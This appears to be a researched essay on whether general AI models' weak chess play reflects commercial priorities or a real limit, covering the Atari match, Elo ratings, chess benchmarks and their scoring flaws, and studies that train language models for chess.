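# Chess, commercial incentives and the uneven abilities of AI models

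## The claim about chess and the terms it needs

General AI models are language models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and sell for many uses, from answering questions to writing software. Their abilities are uneven. Models that can rework a large program or prove a theorem have often played chess badly, although specialist programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s. One explanation is that the companies train models for tasks that earn money, which chess does not. The opposing view is that these companies already spend heavily on showpieces with no direct return, so a missing ability may be a real weakness. The same dispute can arise over almost any task that a model does badly, but chess is a convenient example because playing strength is easy to measure.

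### The Atari match

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600 games console. He ran the cartridge in an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, and chose the beginner level. The console's processor ran at just 1.19 MHz and the game looked only one or two moves ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025).

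ChatGPT lost to the Atari. In Caruso's account, relayed by Slashdot's *ChatGPT Just Got 'Absolutely Wrecked' at Chess*, it confused rooks with bishops, missed pawn forks (a single pawn attacking two pieces) and lost track of where the pieces stood over about 90 minutes. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's abstract piece icons, but its play did not improve when Caruso switched to standard chess notation. It repeatedly asked to start over and eventually conceded. ChatGPT still gave sound advice and explained tactics during the game, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*.

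The match is weak evidence, because the news stories rest on one man's LinkedIn posts about one model, GPT-4o. Tom's Hardware called it OpenAI's newest, though the company already offered o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Both models are now old. The episode is still worth telling because reactions to it were so clearly divided.

Many readers took the loss as proof that language models cannot reason. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the fullest case for that view in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He argued that a chess program starts from a model of the board, which records which piece is on which square and is updated after every move. Language models have no such explicit record. They get through the opening because thousands of games begin the same way and the usual reply is easy to predict.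 By the middle of the game, the position is usually new, so they can no longer rely on memorised sequences and start making illegal moves. In Marcus's best example, ChatGPT moved a queen over a knight, although it had correctly explained, when he asked, that queens cannot do this. He also cited the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who had forced o3 into illegal moves within four and six moves.

Other readers thought the contest was silly. One Slashdot commenter wrote that ChatGPT is a language model with no chess training. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, told Hong in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* that chess is a search problem and that next-word prediction is not search. He said ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code and given a notepad to keep track of the game. Caruso told critics who said he had compared unlike things that losing the board from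 one turn to the next was disappointing whatever the system was built for. He asked whether it was any different from forgetting important context in a conversation.

Marcus and the commenter can both be right about whether ChatGPT was trained on chess, because "training" covers several different things. Marcus assumes that its training included millions of chess games and the rules many times over, while the commenter says that it had no chess training.

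### What it would mean to train a model for chess

Developers (the companies that train and sell general models) build them in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the internet. This collection includes chess even if nobody adds it deliberately, because the web is full of game records, opening guides and arguments about both. A developer can also add more on purpose. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example in an on-stage interview, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and many people attributed this to general progress. Karpathy said the improvement came from someone at OpenAI deciding to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining collection. He qualified this with "I think" and said he had seen it on the internet, so his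 account is not first-hand.

For some years, two further stages, neither of which has much to do with chess, turned the pretrained model into a usable assistant. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists them as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's preferences between answers.

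During 2025, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards joined them as a new major stage. The model attempts a task whose result a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests. An automatic checker marks the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. A set of such tasks together with its checker is called a training environment. Karpathy wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

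Chess would fit this method well. A training environment could show the model a position and have a chess program grade its move, millions of times over, with no human marker. So a shortage of checkable tasks cannot be the reason for weak chess. Karpathy said models are strong in some places and weak in others because of a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He said there are probably many checkable tasks that developers leave out because the resulting ability would not be very useful. He did not name chess as one of them, but the people who make the commercial argument about chess do.

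### The claim and the counter-argument

Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A developer could make a general model strong at chess at modest cost.
2. Developers direct their effort to what serves their business.
3. Strength at chess does not serve it.

The conclusion is that weak chess reflects the developers' priorities and is not a sign of a deeper limit in the models. The second and third premises explain why nobody has made a serious attempt to improve it, but only the first supports the claim about limits. If developers had no interest in chess but a serious attempt would have failed anyway, the commercial explanation would be true and the models would still have a deeper limit.

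Versions of the claim go back at least to November 2024, when programmers were trying to work out why an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess far better than its successors. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* guessed that OpenAI had once thought chess a benchmark worth winning, had given that model special treatment, and had stopped when this brought no sustained press coverage. The motive in this guess is publicity rather than sales, so it offers limited support for the view that developers care only about revenue.

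In podcast remarks transcribed by Gallardo in *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether the ability to play chess should be built into the main model or whether the model should call on an existing chess program as a tool. If using a chess program is good enough for customers, a developer has less reason to pay for building the ability into the model.

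The counter-argument starts from the second premise. Developers pay for capability demonstrations, which are costly public displays of what a model can do that bring in no direct revenue but may attract investors, customers or staff. Chess seems well suited to this because almost everybody knows the game, the result is hard to dispute, and it has a long history as a test of machines. IBM spent several million dollars on Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even earlier, Atari's marketing department used the game's appeal by showing a chess piece on the box of the 1977 console when the company had no chess game in development, according to Atari Archive's *Video Chess*. If strong chess were cheap to add, some developer should have added it for the attention alone. Missing revenue therefore doesn't explain the lack of it, and one possible explanation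 is that chess is hard for the models.

The argument depends on what "serves their business" means. If it means direct revenue, the third premise is easy to accept, but the second is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations. Including publicity and prestige makes the second premise fit the demonstrations, but anyone making the argument must then show that a chess display would be worth less than the displays developers do pay for. The counter-argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a developer willing to fund some showpieces would fund this one, when it might have better uses for the same engineers.

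### Engines, ratings and notation

A chess engine is a program that only plays chess. It keeps an exact record of the board, generates the legal moves, considers the replies to each, then the replies to those, and scores the positions it reaches. The possibilities multiply quickly. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move each. Good engines therefore search the promising sequences and drop the rest.

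Computing power matters less in chess than the Atari headlines implied, and an old, slow machine can be a serious opponent if it runs a program written for the game. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) adapted Stockfish, the leading engine, to a 200 MHz desktop processor from 1995. He estimated that it would play at about 3300 Elo, well beyond any human. Of the roughly 1,335 points that engines on ordinary computers have gained since 1996, he attributed 720 to better programming and the rest to faster hardware.

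Elo ratings turn results into a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%, and one rated 400 points higher about 90%. Kasparov's rating was just under 2800, and Carlini puts present-day Stockfish near 3700. With that gap, the formula gives the human an expected score of less than one point in a hundred games.

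The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating of 2000 has meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool. When the research group Epoch AI asked five people to try its chess test, four had ratings from the US Chess Federation and the fifth had one from the website Chess.com. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) marks the fifth as an online rating, which is sensible because a 2000 from the website and a 2000 from the federation are not the same measurement. Interpreting a rating that a language model earns against other language models requires at least as much care.

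Most tests give the game to a model as text, in one of two notations. Portable Game Notation, or PGN, lists the moves in order. A common opening looks like this:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5`

Each item names a piece and the square it moves to, with no letter for a pawn. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes a single position. After those same moves it reads:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`

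The part before the first space describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Lowercase letters stand for black pieces, capitals for white ones, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest records that Black is to move, which castling moves are still available, whether a special pawn capture called en passant is possible, and two move counters.

The choice of notation changes what a test measures. With a PGN list, the model has to work out the current position before it can choose a move, so a bad move may come from losing track of the pieces rather than from poor judgement. A FEN string gives the position directly. Epoch AI's test uses FEN and asks for one best move, which removes most of the memory problem that made ChatGPT lose to the Atari. *Playing chess with GPT*, the reply to Caruso, similarly argues that a model cannot be expected to keep track of the board across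 many turns, but that an advanced one can suggest legal and moderately competent moves if the program around it supplies the current position each time.

### Capability and displayed capability

A model's displayed capability is what it does in a given product or test. This can fall short of what the same model could do under a different test set-up, meaning different prompts, tools, retries or spending limits. Seven months before the Atari match, a blogger who writes as Dynomight was investigating why chat models, including GPT-4o, the model in that match, played chess so badly. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarised the finding that presenting the game as a chat seemed to damage the play. GPT-4o played much better when Dynomight showed it three worked examples and made it repeat the whole list of moves before choosing the next one.

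Nobody retrained GPT-4o in between. Dynomight changed only the prompt and the form of the answer. The first premise of the commercial argument is about what a general model could do after a developer trained it for chess, and neither a better prompt nor a lost game against an Atari can settle that.

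## How well general models play chess and what the scores measure

Researchers mainly test chess ability by showing a model single positions and checking the move it picks, or by having it play whole games and computing a rating from the results. A model can do well on single positions and badly in whole games, because one that picks a sound move nine times out of ten still makes several bad moves in a typical game. Scores also depend on how long the model may work on a move, what it sees of the board, and what happens when it tries an illegal move.

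### Single positions

The 100 positions in Epoch AI's test appear in no other source. A program produced them by playing out games in which each side's first six moves were random and Stockfish, set to a random strength, chose the rest. Epoch then used Stockfish at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the weakened version had missed. It discarded positions where that move captured an undefended piece, or took a valuable piece with a less valuable one, because such moves are usually obvious. Each usable position took about five games to produce.

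A model may write up to a million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) before it submits a move. Only the best move earns a point, so a decent second choice scores zero, as does an illegal move. Guessing would get about 3% right, since a middlegame position typically offers 30 or more legal moves. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, every leading model scored under 40%.

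Five experienced players tried the test, each answering 20 puzzles. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, one rated 2265 solved 50%, one rated 1700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. The best model of December 2025 scored a little below the lowest of the five. The real gap was probably slightly wider, because the players happened to get a harder sample of puzzles, on which AI models score 5.4 percentage points lower than on the full set.

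These percentages are rough. Someone who would solve half of such puzzles in the long run could easily score between 30% and 70% on a sample of 20, which may be why the player rated 2035 beat the one rated 2265. Even on all 100 puzzles, luck can move a score near 40% by almost ten points in either direction, so a lead of three or four points is, on its own, weak evidence of greater skill.

Developers could also train their models on similar puzzles. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is meant to make that harder. It has the same design, but its 100 positions come from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch does not name.

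### Unfinished answers in the Claude runs

In October 2026 Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the chess test and rated it "Verified". It also found that several configurations of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move. Epoch AI had counted these puzzles as failures, so the published percentages for those models reflected how often they finished as well as how often they found the best move.

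Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 puzzles, gets 50 wrong and never answers the other 20. Its score is 30%, although it solved 37.5% of the puzzles it answered. The higher figure probably overstates its ability, because the model is likely to have run out of budget on the hardest positions. A customer who needs an answer would be right to count all 20 as failures, but they are poor evidence about whether the model could have found the move.

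Version 2 of the test, released on 14 October 2026, handles these cases differently. Most current models can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response. When a response hits that limit, the test program now prompts the model to continue, whereas version 1 recorded no answer. A model that exhausts the full budget for a puzzle must name a move at once, at its lowest reasoning effort (the setting that controls how long a model works before it answers). Epoch also stopped using a language model to extract and judge answers, and now compares the submitted move directly with the answer key. The auditors had found only a negligible number of errors in the extraction and judging.

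They also pointed out that Epoch had recorded runs with different token budgets under the same version number. This matters more for comparisons, because two models with scores on "the same" test might have been allowed different amounts of reasoning. Epoch has since published the code and a log of changes. Epoch could not establish which version of Stockfish had supplied the answers, though this should rarely matter in positions with one clearly best move.

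Epoch re-ran every model it could and no longer shows the old scores. It describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable. The unfinished answers evidently distorted some Claude results but left the overall results much the same. Because the version changed, the difference between the December 2025 figure and a version 2 score is not a reliable measure of progress.

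### Whole games in 2025

A full game tests abilities that a puzzle doesn't, such as turning an advantage into a win and avoiding a serious mistake for 40 moves in a row. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, began with a very weak opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games against it. On every turn the model could request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move, so it didn't need to remember the game. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or went through ten exchanges without moving. The game was a draw after 100 moves.

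Even so, models without reasoning training won only 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% through invalid answers. GPT-4o, the model in the Atari match, drew 90% of its games against the random player. It could play legal moves for a whole game but rarely deliver checkmate, and it was checkmated in two of the 30 games. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won every game.

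Results against a random player say little about human standards, so Kolasani and colleagues had the stronger models play Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable levels. Its lowest level corresponds to about 250 on the scale of the website Chess.com, and each further level adds 125. They then looked for the rating R at which the expected-score formula predicts exactly the total that the model achieved:

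sum over all games of (actual score − expected score at rating R) = 0

The best result was 758, for o3 at low effort. That is only slightly above the average player on the site.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *ChessArena*, using a different design. They had 13 models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, play more than 800 games against one another and against two programs. No model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs and is rated about 1600 on Lichess, a free chess website. A few models did worse than a player that picks moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by giving unusable answers.

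Both studies are now dated, and their limits on thinking make the models look somewhat weaker than they were. Liu and colleagues capped answers at 16,384 tokens for reasoning models and 4,096 for the others, while Epoch allows a million for one puzzle. When Liu and colleagues forbade written reasoning, nearly all the models they tested played badly. The 758 score comes from o3 at low effort, though o3 did better against the random player at medium effort.

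### Illegal moves and knowledge of the board

Gary Marcus attributed ChatGPT's illegal moves to its lack of an explicit record of the board. If he is right, weak play should come mostly from losing track of the pieces, and supplying the position should fix much of it, but the evidence only partly supports these predictions.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) divides 3,500 questions about chess into five groups. The easiest group covers the rules and the state of the board, including the position after up to 15 further moves. The next three cover tactical patterns such as pins and forks, short calculations, and choosing the correct engine evaluation of a position from several options. In the last group, the model picks the comment that best describes a position. The models of 2025 had persistent weaknesses in all five groups, not only in tracking the pieces.

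When Liu and colleagues gave models a position as text and asked them to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made almost no errors. Yet o3 failed to beat Maia-1100, so it could identify legal moves without reliably choosing good ones.

The opposite case appears in *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of one benchmark's results that Anthropic's Claude wrote. jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, posted it on a York University website and links the benchmark to Benjamin Brumfield, a machine learning engineer. The figures are therefore second-hand. The summary's argument is that models fail to keep an adequate picture of the board and that their weak play follows from this. It relies on a measure called coherence:

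coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games without an illegal move

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, at 0.915, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.810. Neither factor can exceed 1, so at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. A rate near 19% would be high, since a person who knows the rules rarely makes an illegal move.

But the ratings in the same summary do not fit its explanation well. GPT-5.4 was the most coherent model but was rated 1029, below the less coherent Gemini at 1149. If illegal moves were the main limit on ratings, GPT-5.4 should have been ahead. The summary also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, and calls this the decisive test. The jump shows how much the test set-up can affect results. The 27% of moves that were still illegal are harder to attribute to a failure to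 track the board, because the model only had to copy a move from the list. It seems more likely that the model failed to follow the instructions or the answer format.

### One model rated 1149 and 2201

In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest *ChessBench* rating of any general model, at 1149. In October, three Princeton researchers, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), rated the same model at 2201 in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2201 would lose about one point in 430 games against a player rated 1149. The two tests differ in several ways, and the *ChessBench* summary omits much of the information needed to compare them.

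| | Bhaskar and colleagues | *ChessBench* summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 1149 |
| Scale | Lichess | Link to human ratings not established |
| Reasoning effort | High | Not given |
| Opponents | Eight engines rated 1978 to 2865 | Not given |
| Games per model | 32 | Not given |
| Illegal moves | No rule given for games | Forfeit |

The Princeton method is easier to check. Each model played four games against each of the eight engines, two with White and two with Black, from two standard openings. The weakest opponent was Stockfish limited to examining ten positions per move. On each turn, the model received the current and earlier positions as text and had to write an analysis before naming its move. By the expected-score formula, a rating of 2201 corresponds to about ten points from the 32 games, nearly all of them against the four weakest engines.

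A rating based on so few games has a wide margin of error. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for it, where E is the expected score in each game:

standard error = 173.7 / √(sum over all games of E × (1 − E))

Games against the strongest engines are lopsided, so they do little to make the estimate more precise. Gemini's standard error is about 90 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2025 to 2375. Its estimated rating is 1,052 points above 1149, and luck could explain perhaps 175 of those points.

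The choice of rating scale can explain some more of the gap. The Princeton paper gives median Lichess ratings of 2730 for grandmasters, 2560 for International Masters and 2470 for FIDE Masters. FIDE, the international chess federation, requires ratings of 2500, 2400 and 2300 for those titles, so Lichess ratings at this level seem to run about 200 points above FIDE's. Even if the *ChessBench* scale matched FIDE's, which nobody has established, most of the gap would remain.

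Reasoning effort probably matters a great deal. Kolasani and colleagues measured how often o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, made blunders, moves that cut its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. It blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort, while the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Gemini at high effort. If the *ChessBench* run used a lower setting, that alone could account for hundreds of points, but the summary does not give the setting.

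How much illegal moves lower a model's rating depends on the strength of its opponents. If Gemini forfeited 19% of its games, the most that its coherence score allows, it would score 40.5% instead of 50% against opponents of its own strength, which would lower its rating by just under 70 points. The loss would be far greater against much weaker opponents, because however well Gemini played, it could never score more than 81%, which corresponds to a rating only about 250 points above theirs. If the opponents averaged 900, a model that won every game it did not forfeit would still be rated only about 1150. Forfeits could therefore explain a small part of the gap or most of it, depending on the opponents' strength, which the summary omits.

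After generous allowances for scale and luck, a gap of more than 600 points remains to be explained by effort, opponents and forfeits, and the published information doesn't show how much each contributed. In April, the same model had a rating of 1869 on another public ranking, between the other two ratings (Doroshenko, 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*).

The Princeton figure is better evidence of how well Gemini 3.1 Pro can play chess. It comes from play against opponents with known ratings at a recorded effort setting, and separate tests in the same study support it. Gemini's first choice avoided a mistake in 89.0% of 1,000 ordinary positions from human games and 82.5% of 1,000 tactical puzzles. A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's choice. These percentages are much higher than those on Epoch's test partly because a good second-best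 move counts as a success in the Princeton tests. A player with a true rating of 1149 would be unlikely to do so well.

### How weak the newest models are

By this measure, the best general models had become strong amateurs by October 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, about 530 points below the median grandmaster on Lichess, a gap that predicts a score of roughly five points in a hundred games against such a player. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071. The 130-point rating gap between the two models corresponds to about three game points over 32 games, which is too small a difference to show which was stronger. A related OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached only 1822 at the same effort setting. Bhaskar and colleagues also built a system that connects a small language model to a specialist chess network, and it reached 2697.

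The models' remaining weakness is mostly unreliability. If 11% of Gemini's moves in ordinary positions are mistakes, it makes about four in a 40-move game, and a strong opponent needs only one or two to win. The models are also expensive to run. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort often cost more than $15, whereas Stockfish needs only an old desktop computer.

Progress has been fast. In August 2025, when Google held a public chess tournament for general models, The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the quality of play "woeful". That year neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could beat an engine rated about 1600 on Lichess. A player rated 2201 on the same site would expect to score about 97% against that engine. Some of this gain comes from letting models think for longer, since Liu and colleagues cut answers off at 16,384 tokens. o3's rating of 758 is a less useful starting point because it is on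 the Chess.com scale and was measured at a low effort setting.

Neither the Princeton study nor the earlier rating studies covered GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have played too few public games so far to show whether either has overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ratings rose by hundreds of points in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that treats bad chess as a fixed property of language models. An explanation now has to account for models that play at a strong amateur level when they can think at length, but still make several serious mistakes a game and remain far behind a cheap specialist program.

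## Whether a developer could train a general model to play chess well

The commercial argument starts from the premise that a developer could make a general model strong at chess at modest cost. People who accept or reject this premise often have different projects in mind:

1. The developer builds a separate program that only plays chess.
2. The developer lets the general model pass the position to a chess engine and repeat the engine's move.
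3. The developer takes a language model and trains it on chess alone, whatever happens to its other abilities.
4. The developer adds chess to a general model that it sells, and the model stays as good as before at everything else.

The argument depends on the last of these projects, because the complaint is about the general models that people buy. Success at the easier projects shows only that certain obstacles don't exist.

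### Specialists and engine calls

Developers can build chess specialists, and Google DeepMind's more recent ones are relevant here because they use the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. In 2024 a DeepMind team trained a transformer to choose moves without searching ahead. The chess engine Stockfish scored positions and moves, and the network learned to predict those scores. The largest training set held 15.3 billion scored moves. During a game the network can play the move with the best predicted score. Bhaskar and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, count it among the transformer engines that play at a nearly superhuman level.

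This result weakens the objection that a transformer cannot play well because chess requires search. Stockfish did the search beforehand, and the network learned to approximate its results. But the network cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so the result is only weak evidence about adding chess to a model that can do both.

In 2025, a second DeepMind team worked with language models that plan in board games. Bhaskar and colleagues cite its work as evidence that a transformer can learn to play well by predicting the next token in chess data. The team also used search to improve estimates of how good each move was, and trained the network to give such estimates directly. The training material was again about games, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that is also trained on many other subjects.

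Calling an engine is far easier than any of this. In the Princeton tests, Stockfish rated 2597 when it could examine 1,000 positions per move, above the median International Master, and 2838 with 3,000, above the median grandmaster. Any general model that can copy a position into a program and copy a move back could play at that level for almost nothing. But the rating would measure the engine's skill, not the model's. One Hacker News commenter wrote that someone who claimed to play chess and then just played Stockfish's moves would raise eyebrows.

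### Language models trained for chess alone

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, seems to be enough to teach it the rules of chess. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems from between 1,000 and a million examples.

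Playing whole games well has been harder. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on games written out as text and reported a rating of 1788 in matches against Stockfish. They call this "professional-level", but the lowest of the three FIDE titles mentioned earlier requires 2300. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the playing strength in this study and in another 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues as modest. In their view, adapting a general language model to chess has proved substantially harder than training a transformer on chess data from the start.

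In their own tests, C1-4B, a model with about four billion parameters that learned chess from material produced by larger language models, lost all 32 of its games. Its first choice of move avoided a mistake in only 38.8% of ordinary positions, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. Chess training evidently did not make up for the much larger model's advantages. The failures all involve small models that researchers could afford to train, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google could do with a large one.

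OpenAI has published some evidence on larger models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used chess puzzles as one test of whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on 50,000 Lichess puzzles and tested them on 5,000 others. For each puzzle, the model read the moves that led to the position and had to name the first move of the solution.

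In one experiment, the researchers trained the models only on puzzles below a certain difficulty rating. Even with a cut-off of 800, which leaves only very easy puzzles, the models did better on the test set as a whole than they had before fine-tuning, but not on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Plausibly, the models learned from the easy puzzles what kind of answer to give, and to look for the best move where they might otherwise have predicted what a human would play, but did not learn the deeper calculation that hard puzzles need.

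Training on a much weaker model's answers also made some of OpenAI's large models worse at puzzles. A developer who wants good chess can avoid this problem, since Stockfish can supply nearly perfect answers in any quantity. But the result shows that adding more chess data does not guarantee better play.

### A language model connected to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues got much better results by giving a language model access to a network that already played well. Their system, Queen, reached a rating of 2697, just below the median grandmaster's, and explains its moves in English.

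The system's chess knowledge comes from a 240-million-parameter network in the Leela Chess Zero family, which represents the board as 64 items, one per square, and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters and little or no chess-specific training, writes the English. Sixteen bridge layers connect the two and let SmolLM3 use what Leela has computed about the squares as it writes. Each bridge layer has a gate that starts closed, so that the untrained bridge does not disrupt the language model, and opens gradually during training.

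The researchers first trained the system on questions that a program could answer exactly. The easiest were about which piece stood on a given square. Later questions were about which captures were possible, and then about the pieces and possible captures after one to eight further moves. The researchers added new tokens for the squares and pieces, partly because words such as "bishop" and "knight" have other meanings. They trained only these tokens and the bridge, leaving Leela and SmolLM3 unchanged. By the end of this stage, the system's accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent, was 96% on the hardest type of question and at least 99% on the others.

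The system could now answer questions about a board but had never written an analysis. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions, which cost $652.35, and discarded the analyses that recommended illegal or clearly bad moves. They used the remaining 8,602 as training and validation examples. After this step, the system had a rating of 1782.

The remaining gain came from seven rounds of what the researchers call iterative search distillation. It builds on an old idea about games, which is that the value of a position follows from the values of the positions one move later. If value means the expected score of the player to move, then

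value of a position = the highest, over all legal moves, of (1 − value of the position after that move)

The rule uses subtraction because the opponent moves next. A player who looks one move ahead and applies it will usually judge a position better than at first glance. A system that then learns to make the improved judgement at first glance can look ahead again, starting from a better first judgement.

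Queen's training does this with written analyses in place of numbers. In each round:

1. The current model analyses a position and proposes three promising moves.
2. It then analyses the position after each of those moves.
3. If one of these further analyses contains a mistake, the procedure moves on to that position and starts again from there.
4. Otherwise another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three into one analysis of the original position.
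5. The researchers keep the merged analysis only if its main line improves on the original one.
6. They fine-tune the model on the 150,000 or more analyses that survive.

Stockfish determines what counts as a mistake and whether a line has improved, and it supplies a good move when all three proposals are bad. The system therefore learns in a loop supervised by a much stronger player, rather than teaching itself chess from nothing.

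The researchers also tried a version that started from analyses a program had assembled from templates, without help from GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported the first three rounds of this version.

| Stage | Queen | Version started from templates |
|---|---|---|
| After the first analyses | 1782 | 2115 |
| Round 1 | 2024 | 2432 |
| Round 2 | 2187 | 2476 |
| Round 3 | 2346 | 2497 |
| Round 4 | 2539 | Not reported |
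| Round 5 | 2434 | Not reported |
| Round 6 | 2559 | Not reported |
| Round 7 | 2697 | Not reported |

The drop in round 5 may be due to chance, since 32 games give only a rough rating, but the overall rise of 915 points is much too large to be luck. The template version was stronger at every stage where the researchers compared the two versions, so the method does not depend on borrowing from a leading general model.

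It does seem to depend on Leela. When the researchers removed the chess network and gave SmolLM3 a complete list of the pieces as text, they reported a rating of 514, which is best read as "too weak for this test to measure". They report the same rating for C1-4B, which lost every game, and a player with no points has no calculable rating because any sufficiently low number fits the results. By the expected-score formula, even a player rated 1200 would average only about a tenth of a point over 32 games against these opponents.

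After the first analyses, the full system's first move avoided a mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7% without Leela and 1.3% with Leela but without the question-and-answer stage, so connecting an expert network didn't help until the language model had learned to use it.

Both comparisons stop at the first stage, because the later rounds were too costly to repeat. A language model without Leela had therefore trained on fewer than 9,000 analyses, while Queen trained on well over a million across seven rounds. The 514 figure shows that the chess network makes a small model learn much faster, but how strong the model would eventually become without it remains unknown.

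Queen does not simply copy Leela's preferred move and add a commentary. The researchers tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. Queen may still rely heavily on Leela's judgement, since it could use Leela's evaluation of a position and pick another of several good moves.

Queen is best described as a specialized chess model that can also talk. Three university researchers built it around a small public language model, which makes the commercial premise more plausible in one respect, because a large developer has far more resources. But nobody sells Queen as a general assistant, and most of its chess ability comes from a network that someone else had trained only for chess.

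### The chess games in GPT-4's training data

The closest thing to a test of whether a developer could train a general model to play chess well came on 18 September 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model that continues whatever text the user supplies. The programmer Grant Slatton, who had earlier found that ChatGPT with GPT-4 could not really play chess, announced that the new model played at around 1800 Elo. Mathieu Acher checked this figure in *Debunking the Chessboard*.

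Within days, Carlini (2023) explained in *Playing chess with large language models* why this was new. Machine learning programs had beaten the best humans for years, but their designers had built the board, the pieces and the aim of the game into them, then trained them through self-play. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, by contrast, was a general-purpose language model.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN notation, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. The games contained those players' mistakes, so they were not a collection of best moves.

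The rating filter is the most revealing detail because, although chess games turn up on the web anyway, a minimum rating suggests that someone prepared the collection with care. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) was wrong, at least about GPT-4, when it still said nearly a year later that language models have at most trained on "some chess-adjacent texts" and that playing chess against them was therefore a daft idea.

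Burns and colleagues did not give the number of games or the reason for including them, but an outside estimate of the amount of chess in OpenAI's training data appeared the same month. A short program in *Fraction chess* (rgreenblatt, 2023) generated 6,400 texts with davinci-002, another OpenAI completion model, and searched them for strings typical of chess notation, such as the symbol for castling. The program gave the model no prompt, and an unprompted model tends to produce the kinds of documents it trained on, in roughly the same proportions. *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, a forum post with the results, reports that chess games made up 4% of the texts from davinci-002 and 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002.

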